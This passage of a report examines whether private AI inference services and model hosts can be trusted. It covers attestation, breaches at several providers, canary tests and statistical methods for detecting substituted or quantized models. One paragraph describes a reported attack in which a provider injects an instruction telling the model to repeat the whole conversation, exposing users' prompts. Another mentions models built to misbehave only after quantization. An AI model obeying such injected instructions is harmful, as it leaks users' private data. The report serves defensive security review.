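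The smaller providers have had much less professional review. In 2025 the firm zkSecurity audited dstack, the container system that NEAR AI and Phala use and that Venice's encrypted service therefore also depends on. Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software behind these three services, and of no reward programme for security researchers that covers them. Even a perfect audit of dstack would not have covered the flaws that led to NEAR AI's breach, because they were in the inference engine and proxy.

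### Daily checks and staged verdicts

Volunteers have done most of the ongoing review. Miller's registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, fetches attestations from several services every day and tests evidence such as the nonce, Intel's signature and the GPU. It had 22 entries in early May 2026. Only one, an encrypted GLM-5 model from Venice, passed every check that applied to it. Seven others had returned an error or no answer.

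The registry also gives each service a verdict, based on a checklist that includes items a program can't test. The requirements for Stage 1 include a reproducible measurement of the service's code and no backdoors or debugging access. Services that fall short are rated Stage 0. The verdicts in early May were as follows.

| Service | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with a strict client | Stage 1 | Configuration changes appear on a public blockchain, and the client refuses a new configuration until someone has reviewed it |
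| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The settings that the operator controls don't affect the path of the prompt |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 | The result depends on which company runs the model, and Venice's instructions for AI agents leave out the standard checks |
| Phala's models, sold through the gateway RedPill | Stage 0 | The operator can log in to the machines |
| Models from Chutes, sold through RedPill | Stage 0 | The attestation lacks evidence about the GPU and the configuration |

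The verdicts sometimes conflicted with the automatic checks. Tinfoil reached Stage 1 although the program had verified none of its entries that day. Two of Phala's models passed the checks on the nonce, Intel's signature, the encryption key, the GPU and the committed configuration, but Phala got Stage 0.

The passes were also less reliable than they appeared. The registry relies, by its own disclosure, on a Phala library that reads signed statements from Intel and NVIDIA without checking the signatures.

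The Stage 1 verdict covers only whether the operator could secretly change the software. A service can do well on that while running an engine with a serious flaw. NEAR AI held Stage 1 in May and suffered its break-in six months later.

### Venice's reply key

Venice resells models that NEAR AI and Phala run, with end-to-end encryption that should let only the protected machine read a prompt. In November 2026 KTibow, a security researcher, reported a way around this encryption. The client sends a key with each request, and the machine uses that key to encrypt its answer. But the key is outside the encrypted part of the request, in a header that Venice's server rewrites every time. Miller says that an insider at Venice or anyone who broke into its servers could substitute their own key and read the answers.

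KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could also get the prompts by adding an instruction that tells the model to repeat everything so far, then reading the whole conversation in the answer.

Attestation would not reveal this attack, because the protected machine runs the right software and that software works as intended. To prevent the attack, the client would have to put the reply key inside the encryption and also stop anyone else from adding messages to the conversation.

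Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had not reported the flaw. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program that encrypts requests to Venice. Posting as Juraj (2026) in August, Bednar wrote that the design was "not bad" but did not guarantee end-to-end encryption in its current form. His general conclusion was correct, but he missed the simplest way to exploit the problem.

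Bednar (2026) worries less about the chip makers, arguing in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that Intel would not risk its reputation by giving firms as small as Phala or Venice the keys to forge attestations. That seems right about deliberate help, but researchers have also extracted such keys without a chip maker's help. The failures at these small providers in 2026 came from software and configuration, so reviewers were probably right to focus on those.

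### teemoon's near miss at NEAR AI

teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July 2026, dozens in all. Miller reports that its August reviews noted that the control functions of SGLang, NEAR AI's inference engine, required no password. In September teemoon added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests away from them. Two months later the intruder got a request past the proxy and used one of those functions to run code. teemoon's own account admits that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" steps of the attack.

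Each observation was accurate. But a missing password behind a working proxy looks like a minor flaw unless the reviewer knows that one of the functions can execute the data it receives. Teemoon would have had to learn this from SGLang's code for updating weights, which NEAR AI did not write, and then look for a request that the proxy let through by mistake.

A reviewer can guard against this by assuming that the next barrier fails and asking what an attacker could do then. The finding was reason enough for NEAR AI to set a password, an easy fix, even without knowing how anyone would exploit its absence. NEAR AI says it now analyses the inference software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

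### Phala from May to November

On 5 May 2026 Miller's registry recorded that Phala's models on RedPill all started from a development version of dstack's system image, which included debugging tools and a server for remote logins. When a machine started, a script took a key from the operator's settings and gave its holder full administrator access. The measurement covered the script but not the key. A month earlier, Trail of Bits had described a very similar weakness at Meta, where unmeasured settings could also let the operator in.

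The attestation was accurate, and anyone who examined it could see that Phala's staff were able to log in to machines they should not have had access to. According to the registry, Phala could remove this access by switching to the production image.

Phala had another problem within weeks. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to cloud customers' CVMs. The script may have read secrets that the machines had decrypted. Phala puts the first confirmed change at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's monitoring had detected anything, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later. On the RedPill machines, the measurement covered the start-up script. If the same was true here, a client that accepted only known configurations would have refused the altered machines.

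Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, also warned Phala before November. According to Miller, he reported that some of Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode.

Meanwhile, the security company Dragos was testing AI services without relying on attestation. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos researchers planted canary tokens in two million prompts. These are unique web links and fake login credentials that have no other use, so any attempt to use one means that somebody read the prompt containing it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the period as July to November and says Dragos found intruders inside three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

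The largest breach involved a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole all of these requests and tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. If the sender had encrypted the prompts for an attested machine, an attacker in that position would have obtained only unreadable data.

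OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, announced its response on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The label means that the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

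Miller, citing a post on X, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The traffic figures support this in Phala's case. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its business, and has sent nothing since 11 November. OpenRouter also links to a preliminary incident report by Phala.

Drawing on Phala's later, more detailed report, Miller explains that the attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection, and reached a server running in a developer bypass mode. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

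### Did clients ignore public evidence?

Outsiders had known for six months that Phala ran development software in production, and its traffic continued. This suggests that the evidence was public and no client refused it. But the images the registry recorded in May let Phala's own staff log in, while the attacker in November used the dashboard and the bypass mode. Nobody has shown that the login path played any part, and Phillips's warning was closer to what happened.

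Most of the people whose prompts went to Phala also received no attestation that they could have rejected. They sent their prompts to OpenRouter, which could read them and passed them on to Phala. OpenRouter's software was the client that could have checked Phala's machines. OpenRouter has now promised regular canary tests and checks on where providers forward requests, but it didn't mention checking attestations in its announcement.

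Customers who did connect directly might not have known which attestations to reject. Venice tells developers to refuse those from TEEs in debug mode, but checking the hardware's debug flag would probably not detect a development image, which can run with hardware debugging switched off. Developers need an explicit list of accepted images, like the one in hermes-agent, the client that detected NEAR AI answering with the wrong model.

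Miller acknowledges that TEE-based providers are overrepresented among the three that OpenRouter removed, since TEE-based providers together carry at most 0.5% of its traffic. Three removals are too few to show much about whether TEEs make a provider safer. Traffic share is also a poor basis for comparison, because a small provider can suffer a breach as easily as a large one. A better basis would be how many TEE-based providers and how many others Dragos tested.

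### Canaries and broken promises

Canaries can test a provider that publishes nothing. Dragos also used them to find leaks that involved no break-in. On one marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and kept customers' prompts. One seller, apparently working from home in France, tried passwords found in two prompts.

Dragos put links in test prompts and sent them to the models of an unnamed Chinese AI lab. The lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". In another case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

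The Chinese developer MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's announcement on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests, including some marked "zero data retention", and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts had reached third parties.

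How much a quiet canary test proves depends on the thief. Suppose that a thief copies a fraction f of a provider's requests and tries out a fraction u of the keys in them. With n planted keys, the chance of detecting the thief is

1 − (1 − fu)ⁿ.

If the thief copies one request in a thousand and tries one stolen key in ten, 10,000 planted keys give a 63% chance of detection. No number of canaries will detect a thief who only reads the prompts and never uses a key or opens a link. Attestation combined with a thorough review can rule out some of this silent copying in advance, but only for software that the reviewer has read and that the client requires the service to run.

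### Reviewing every release

Trail of Bits examined the version of Private Processing that Meta was about to launch. The audit removed mistakes from the design, which should be a lasting benefit, but a later release can introduce new ones. teemoon had dozens of NEAR AI images to review in about four months, and no company is likely to pay for a full professional audit of every one.

Clients such as hermes-agent, which waits for a reviewer to approve each new NEAR AI configuration, therefore need quicker reviews. The approval is also only as reliable as the review, and teemoon missed the attack despite looking at every image.

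AI models have made reviewing cheaper. Bednar improved the checks in the Venice software and audited the service in a few days, using Qwen 3.8-Max for the audit and Claude Opus 5 to verify the results. Few volunteers could have afforded that much expert time before. But the audit and the other reviews all missed the reply key, so cheap reviews that examine the same code in the same way may miss the same flaws.

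Dragos' *Refuted by Default*, which describes AI-driven review of industrial software, suggests one way to improve these reviews. Dragos' system used to reason file by file. It now starts by mapping which parts of the software are reachable from the internet, what those parts trust, and which of them touch something worth stealing. It then looks for flaws that would move an attacker one step along the map. Such a map might have connected teemoon's two observations about NEAR AI.

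Dragos's system also dismisses a suspected flaw if it finds an existing defence against it, which reduces false alarms. At NEAR AI that defence was the proxy, so a reviewer following this rule would have dismissed the missing password unless they had also tested whether the proxy worked.

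## When do two deployments count as running the same language model?

Two services can load the same weights file and still answer the same question differently. Whether they count as running the same model depends on what has to match. There are at least four standards, listed here from strict to loose.

| Standard | Two deployments are the same if | A pair that passes this standard but fails the next |
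|---|---|---|
| Identical files | Their weights have the same hash | One server at a quiet hour and at a busy hour, when it words many answers differently |
| Identical output | The same prompt returns exactly the same text with random choice switched off | Two servers that always agree on the likeliest token, although one gives it a 50% chance and the other 90% |
| Matching probabilities | Their next-token probabilities differ by at most a stated tolerance, or their answers follow the same distribution | Two servers with tiny differences at each token that add up over a long calculation and lower one server's score |
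| Equal scores | They do equally well on chosen tasks | None, as this is the loosest standard |

The second standard usually means greedy decoding, in which the engine always picks the most likely token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that users often get answers sampled from the full probability distribution, which a greedy test doesn't compare. A stricter version also requires the same text when the engine samples with a fixed random seed.

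A strict tolerance for each token can still be very loose for a long answer. If two servers' next-token probabilities overlap by at least 99.9% at every step, and their random draws are matched as closely as possible, the chance that both write the same n tokens is at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound is 99% for ten tokens but about 0.01% for 9,000, a plausible length for a reasoning model's answer.

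Equal benchmark scores don't show that two deployments run the same model. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Both got about 94% right, with overlapping margins of error.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In the number format that most programming languages use by default,

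(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Language models usually calculate with far fewer digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total rounds back to 1 each time. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in either order.

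A model sums thousands of products for each number it computes. GPUs split these sums into parts, and the split depends on several things besides the prompt.

- **Batch size:** the engine processes several customers' requests together and chooses kernels partly by the number of tokens in the batch. Two kernels for the same sum can round it differently.
- **Stored results:** if the engine reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50, it groups the numbers differently than if it reads all 150 at once.
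- **Parallel layout:** when several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum and they then combine the parts. Four GPUs produce different parts from two.
- **Kernel library:** Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that one of NVIDIA's standard libraries gave different answers to an identical prompt even when the server handled nothing else.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of the differences, following research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

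Most of these errors have no visible effect. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a small error matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, a logit at the 280th step moved from 24.625 to 24.5. That is the smallest possible change in BF16 for a number of that size, but it reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the answer diverged.

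Yuan and colleagues show a similar near-tie. In one run the model ranked "know" above "have", 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another it ranked "have" above "know", 46.65% to 46.64%.

Xin and colleagues measured how often this happens under greedy decoding. They gave a server the GSM8K problems eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once, changing nothing else. Qwen's text differed between loads on 790 of the 1,319 problems, and its final answer differed on 33. Llama's text differed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Qi and colleagues tested tool use with 188 requests that ask a model to call a function in another program. Changing the batch changed the call in two of them.

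Average scores hide most of these changes. If, out of n answers, b change from correct to wrong and c change from wrong to correct, the score moves by only (c − b)/n. Qwen's best and worst GSM8K scores were 94.01% and 93.71%, a difference of four problems, although 33 answers had changed.

Reasoning models are more sensitive because they write longer answers. Yuan and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, compared with less than two points for two models that don't reason at length. The length of the reasoning model's answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both variations disappeared in FP32. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one changed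 answer moves the score by more than three points.

### Getting the same bits every time

An engine can avoid the effect of other customers' requests by using batch-invariant kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Xin and colleagues write the output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, D the engine and hardware, T a fixed set of kernel choices, and B the state of the batch. The service is batch-invariant if y is the same for every B.

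Thinking Machines released such kernels in September 2025. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (zhu-weijie, 2025) summarises the company's test, which sent the same prompt 1,000 times. The default kernels gave 80 different answers, and the new ones gave the same answer every time.

The early versions were slow, partly because they replaced several fast kernels with one that suits every batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the whole batch's throughput fell by 56% when one request that needed deterministic output was added to ten that didn't. Xin and colleagues found that the inference engines vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token in their deterministic modes as they normally do. The slowdown was worst on overloaded servers with growing queues.

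Newer methods slow the model down much less. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the differences come from switching between them. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernel in advance for each kind of workload and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It can be much slower if that choice doesn't suit the actual traffic. In one case, long documents took more than four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents.

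Another approach is to keep the batch's shape constant so that ordinary kernels always divide the work the same way. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. Qi and colleagues' BlockLock also pads requests to fixed lengths, and one version had only 0.5–0.8% more delay than ordinary batching in PyTorch. It guarantees identical output only if the batch size stays fixed.

The high overhead that made identical output impractical in 2025 is therefore mostly gone, but the guarantee of identical output covers only one deployment. Detent's outputs match only on the same engine and hardware with the same fixed choices, and keeping them identical across different numbers of GPUs requires additional special kernels. A customer comparing two companies' services can't expect identical text even if both companies are honest and use deterministic engines.

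### What quantization changes

Quantization rounds the weights themselves. Suppose a group of four weights is 0.70, 0.33, −0.26 and 0.14. A simple 4-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, along with one step size for the whole group, here 0.1. The stored numbers are 7, 3, −3 and 1, so the engine calculates with 0.7, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. If all four inputs are 1, the weighted sum falls from 0.91 to 0.80. With 8 bits, the step size would be about 0.0055, and no weight would move by more than 0.003.

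Rounding errors partly cancel in a real model, which has far more weights. Gao and colleagues compared short text continuations from Llama-3.1-8B and its quantized copies. With 250 samples from each, their statistical test distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original in every trial, but an 8-bit copy in only 7% of trials, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. It distinguished the much larger Llama-3.1-70B from the original in 75% of trials, less often than the 4-bit copy.

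The lower MMLU score of Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit copy of the same model suggests that a detectable difference can lower accuracy, though it need not. Individual answers can also change even when average accuracy does not, for the same reason as with batch size.

Short tests probably understate how much quantization harms reasoning. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Moonshot AI, explains that long outputs reveal damage from quantization that short benchmarks hide. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks other companies' copies of them using AIME problems with answers of up to 98,304 tokens. Safety results for the original model may also not hold for a quantized copy, because someone can design a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

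Some services round intermediate results as well as weights. Xin and colleagues note that one 8-bit method sets the rounding step size using numbers from the whole batch, so one customer's prompt can change how another customer's intermediate results are rounded.

### Settings that leave the weights alone

A provider can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing the weights, for example by changing the chat template. The template arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and earlier replies into the single text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM with Moonshot's published weights. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls (requests to use an outside program), while the vLLM server made 218.

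The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped the option that tells the template to add the marker opening the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. A third fault made vLLM discard otherwise valid calls because their labels had the wrong format. After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 971 by one count in the account and 1,007 by another. Before the repairs, the two deployments met the strictest standard in the table but not the loosest.

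Sampling settings also matter. Besides temperature, they include top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, and penalties for repetition. Moonshot traced many of the poor scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong settings, and its API now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting substitute models, reports that honest providers often leave these settings undocumented. It found that even a model developer's own service applied a penalty of about 1.5 to words already used.

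Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, that show the effect of other settings.

- **Reasoning effort:** on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent.
- **Context:** on 26 March it introduced a feature that should have removed old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug removed it again at every later turn, so the assistant forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
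- **System prompt:** on 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says none of this affected its API or the system that runs the models. A hash of the weights, or even an attestation of the whole inference server, could have stayed the same throughout.

### Three faults at Anthropic

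InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account of how three separate bugs in its serving stack degraded Claude's performance in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
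| A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Very unlikely tokens sometimes appeared in answers |
| A compiler bug in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | Errors in choosing tokens |

The dates of the first fault come from Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, adds that the second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It also says the faulty routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Even if only a small share of requests were misrouted, a few people could therefore get consistently worse service.

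Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed faults. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says it holds them to strict equivalence standards. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand, but customers could not check this independently, since a deliberate change and a compiler bug can produce the same symptoms.

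### Comparing hosts of one open model

With open models, the developer can test other companies' services against its own. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and measures two things. The first is whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's API, expressed as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host made. The second is how many calls have the right format. The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2.

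| Service or engine | F1 | Tool calls | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73.13% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Moonshot also compared its own API with itself over several runs. The average F1 was only 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, because sampling is random, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. Any realistic test of whether two deployments run the same model needs this kind of baseline, or it will reject the original model.

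A host can get a low format score without having changed the weights. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered, and vLLM lacked it. Together and three other hosts scored 72–73%, close to SGLang's result, so they may have been running a standard engine without that component. The low F1 scores at Groq and Nebius are harder to explain this way, but the test can't distinguish altered weights from a bad template or wrong settings.

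Moonshot sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the reference, so it has an interest in rivals doing badly. It has published the testing program and half of the test set, which lets others check the results but also lets hosts prepare for the questions. The verifier's newer version has six checks and takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, one check tests whether the host refuses forbidden sampling settings.

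The choice of host can matter a lot to customers. Clark (2025), writing for the gateway OpenRouter in *Provider Variance*, says that the same weights at the same precision should in theory give the same results, but in practice they don't. OpenRouter began sending some requests only to hosts that handled tools well. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that these hosts scored 10–20% higher than the default choice on two tests of tool use. OpenRouter now re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes.

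### Can a quantized copy keep the name?

Few people would defend secretly selling a 4-bit copy as the original, but people disagree about whether a host can sell the copy under the original's name if it discloses the conversion somewhere in its documentation.

Researchers use different criteria for whether two deployments run the same model. Gao and colleagues take the developer's full-precision weights as the reference and count any quantization as a distortion, but they object mainly to distortions that users don't know about. *API-TAIL* counts hosts as ordinary honest providers if they use 16-bit or 8-bit weights or don't state their precision. It groups 4-bit hosts separately, with those that add their own system prompt or ignore the temperature setting.

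The number of bits alone doesn't show whether a host is running the original model, because some originals are already quantized. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model that the developer releases in 4-bit form, so a host serving K2.6 with 4-bit weights may be using exactly the files that Moonshot published. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that Moonshot trained the later Kimi K3 to work in a 4-bit format.

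A host can reasonably defend a good 8-bit conversion by arguing that no two services give identical text anyway, and that customers benefit from a cheaper copy that does the same work. But customers choose a model by name because of published test results, and those results apply to the tested version. A note about precision on the host's website also won't reach a program that requests the model through a gateway.

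The fairest rule seems to be that a model's plain name should refer only to the developer's released files, run with the recommended settings. The name of a converted copy should include its precision and who converted it, and programs should use this full name to request it. The host can then claim that the copy is equivalent if, on a stated test, its outputs differ from the original's no more than the original's outputs differ from one run to another.

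A public claim of identity has to cover more than the weights. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, presents a program that starts a local model only if the file has the declared size and hash, and that records the engine and its settings. Fisa notes that a matching hash doesn't prove who published the file, and that the program's unsigned records don't prove to anyone else what ran. For a commercial service, a fuller claim might look like this invented example:

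```
name:        example-70b-fp8-host-a
original:    sha256 5e20...b7c4, signed by Example Lab
weights:     sha256 91af...03dd, 8-bit, public conversion recipe
engine:      vLLM 0.26.0, four H100 GPUs
template:    sha256 c81e...4a90
system:      no added prompt
context:     128,000 tokens; longer prompts refused
sampling:    temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, no penalties
reasoning:   high effort unless the customer changes it
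test:        4,000 tool requests; F1 83% against original
baseline:    original against itself, F1 84%; pass mark 80%
applies to:  every request, 1-31 October
```

The last line prevents a host from testing one good server and sending customers to untested ones. A company that uses several kinds of chip would need a separate engine line and test result for each. Anthropic's TPU faults, for example, would not have shown up in a test of its NVIDIA servers.

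## Can a customer detect a cheaper model from its answers alone?

A customer who doubts that a service runs the model it sells can send it prompts and compare the answers with those from a source they trust. For an open model, the source can be the developer's weights running on the customer's own computer. For a closed model bought from a reseller, it is usually the developer's official API. The wording of a model's answers varies even when the prompt is the same, so the comparison has to be statistical.

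Cai and colleagues state the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, as P = Q for every prompt the customer might send, where P is the distribution of the trusted source's answers and Q is the distribution of the suspect service's. A test reduces the two sets of answers to one number and flags the service if that number passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an honest service, and testers often set it at 5%. Power is the probability of flagging a service that has switched models. Customers need to know both, because a test that flags every service has 100% power but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

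### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues developed Model Equality Testing, which later researchers still use as a baseline. It works as follows.

1. The customer sends both services the same 25 prompts, each an extract from Wikipedia, and collects ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each prompt.
2. For two continuations of the same prompt, the customer counts the positions at which both have the same token. Call this number k.
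3. They average k over pairs from the trusted source, over pairs from the suspect service, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. They add the first two averages and subtract twice the third, which gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

In symbols,

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average, y and y′ are answers from P, and z and z′ are answers from Q. Suppose that two answers from the same service match at 12 positions on average, but a mixed pair matches at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both services ran the same model, mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions, and the result would be close to zero.

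To judge whether an MMD of 6 is unusually large, the customer can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test flags the service.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that were quantized or had a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11. Some of these gave answers further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that an outsider could run such an audit cheaply.

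*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service to each prompt and is designed to avoid query patterns that a dishonest provider could recognise. The customer sends the service an ordinary prompt, then generates many answers to the same prompt, for example 100, with their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how highly their copy ranked the tokens in it, and compare the service's score with the others. If the service's answer scores above 83 of the 100, its rank is 0.83. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service is honest, and tend to bunch together if it runs a substitute. The test can also reveal quantization and harmful fine-tuning, but it needs the real weights, so customers can't use it on closed models.

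### The verdict of 2025

Cai and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing and several other methods against providers that might be evading detection. They concluded that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method exists" for reliably auditing a determined adversary.

The evidence against detection was strongest for quantization. Text classifiers trained to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit copies were always between 48% and 52% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores were also too close to be useful. Qwen2-72B scored 82.17% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 81.99%. Requiring an exact text match would have rejected honest services. Across 100 prompts with random sampling turned off, no commercial service's answers exactly matched those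 of a local copy.

Detection was even harder when only some of the answers came from the cheaper model. When an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model supplied 20% of the answers, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but few providers return them in full, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. A provider could also recognise standard test prompts and send only those to the real model.

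Most of these experiments tested 8-bit copies, which are about the hardest substitutes to detect, so they provide little evidence about a reseller who replaces a flagship model with one a tenth of the price. But the point about recognised prompts applies to any substitute.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Several tests from 2026 look for something that varies a lot between models but little between honest hosts of the same model, instead of comparing whole answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts. Most models know common facts, and no model answers very obscure questions consistently, but for some questions in between, one model repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often don't give that answer. In tests of four models, the reference model repeated its own answers to such questions 84–93% of the time,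 while other models gave those answers 44–79% of the time.

1. **Finding questions.** The tester asks the trusted source to propose numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. They ask for each fact again with different prompts and settings and keep it only if the answers agree within a tolerance, here 3 °C. They can also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
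2. **Calibration.** The tester asks the trusted source every remaining question once more and counts how often it disagrees with its stored answers. From this they calculate p₀, a cautious upper limit on an honest service's rate of disagreement.
3. **Audit.** The tester sends the questions to the suspect service. If k of its n usable answers differ from the stored ones, they calculate Pr(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀. They flag the service if the result is below 5%.

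Fang and colleagues kept 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model's own answers disagreed with each other on 4.3% of them. This gives a p₀ of about 6.4%, so the test flags a service whose answers disagree with the model's on more than about 8% of the questions.

The KBF tests covered every pairing of 16 models. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price band, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. A second round in September 2026, with new questions and 28 endpoints, also produced no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 6.6%, all 44 checks would still come back clean about one time in 20, so the results don't establish that false alarms are extremely rare. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67 once the questions were ready.

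KBF also did not mistake honest differences between hosts for model substitutions. Fang and colleagues repeated the test on five models with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents. KBF caught all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 honest set-ups. Model Equality Testing also caught all 60 substitutions but falsely flagged 29 of the 30 honest set-ups.

### Ordinary prompts and unusual answers

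*API-TAIL* takes a different approach to honest variation. The method needs the claimed model's weights but no special questions.

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts, once each.
2. They run each answer through their own copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising each token is, sₜ = −log(the token's probability).
3. They compare the total with what the model would expect of its own writing:

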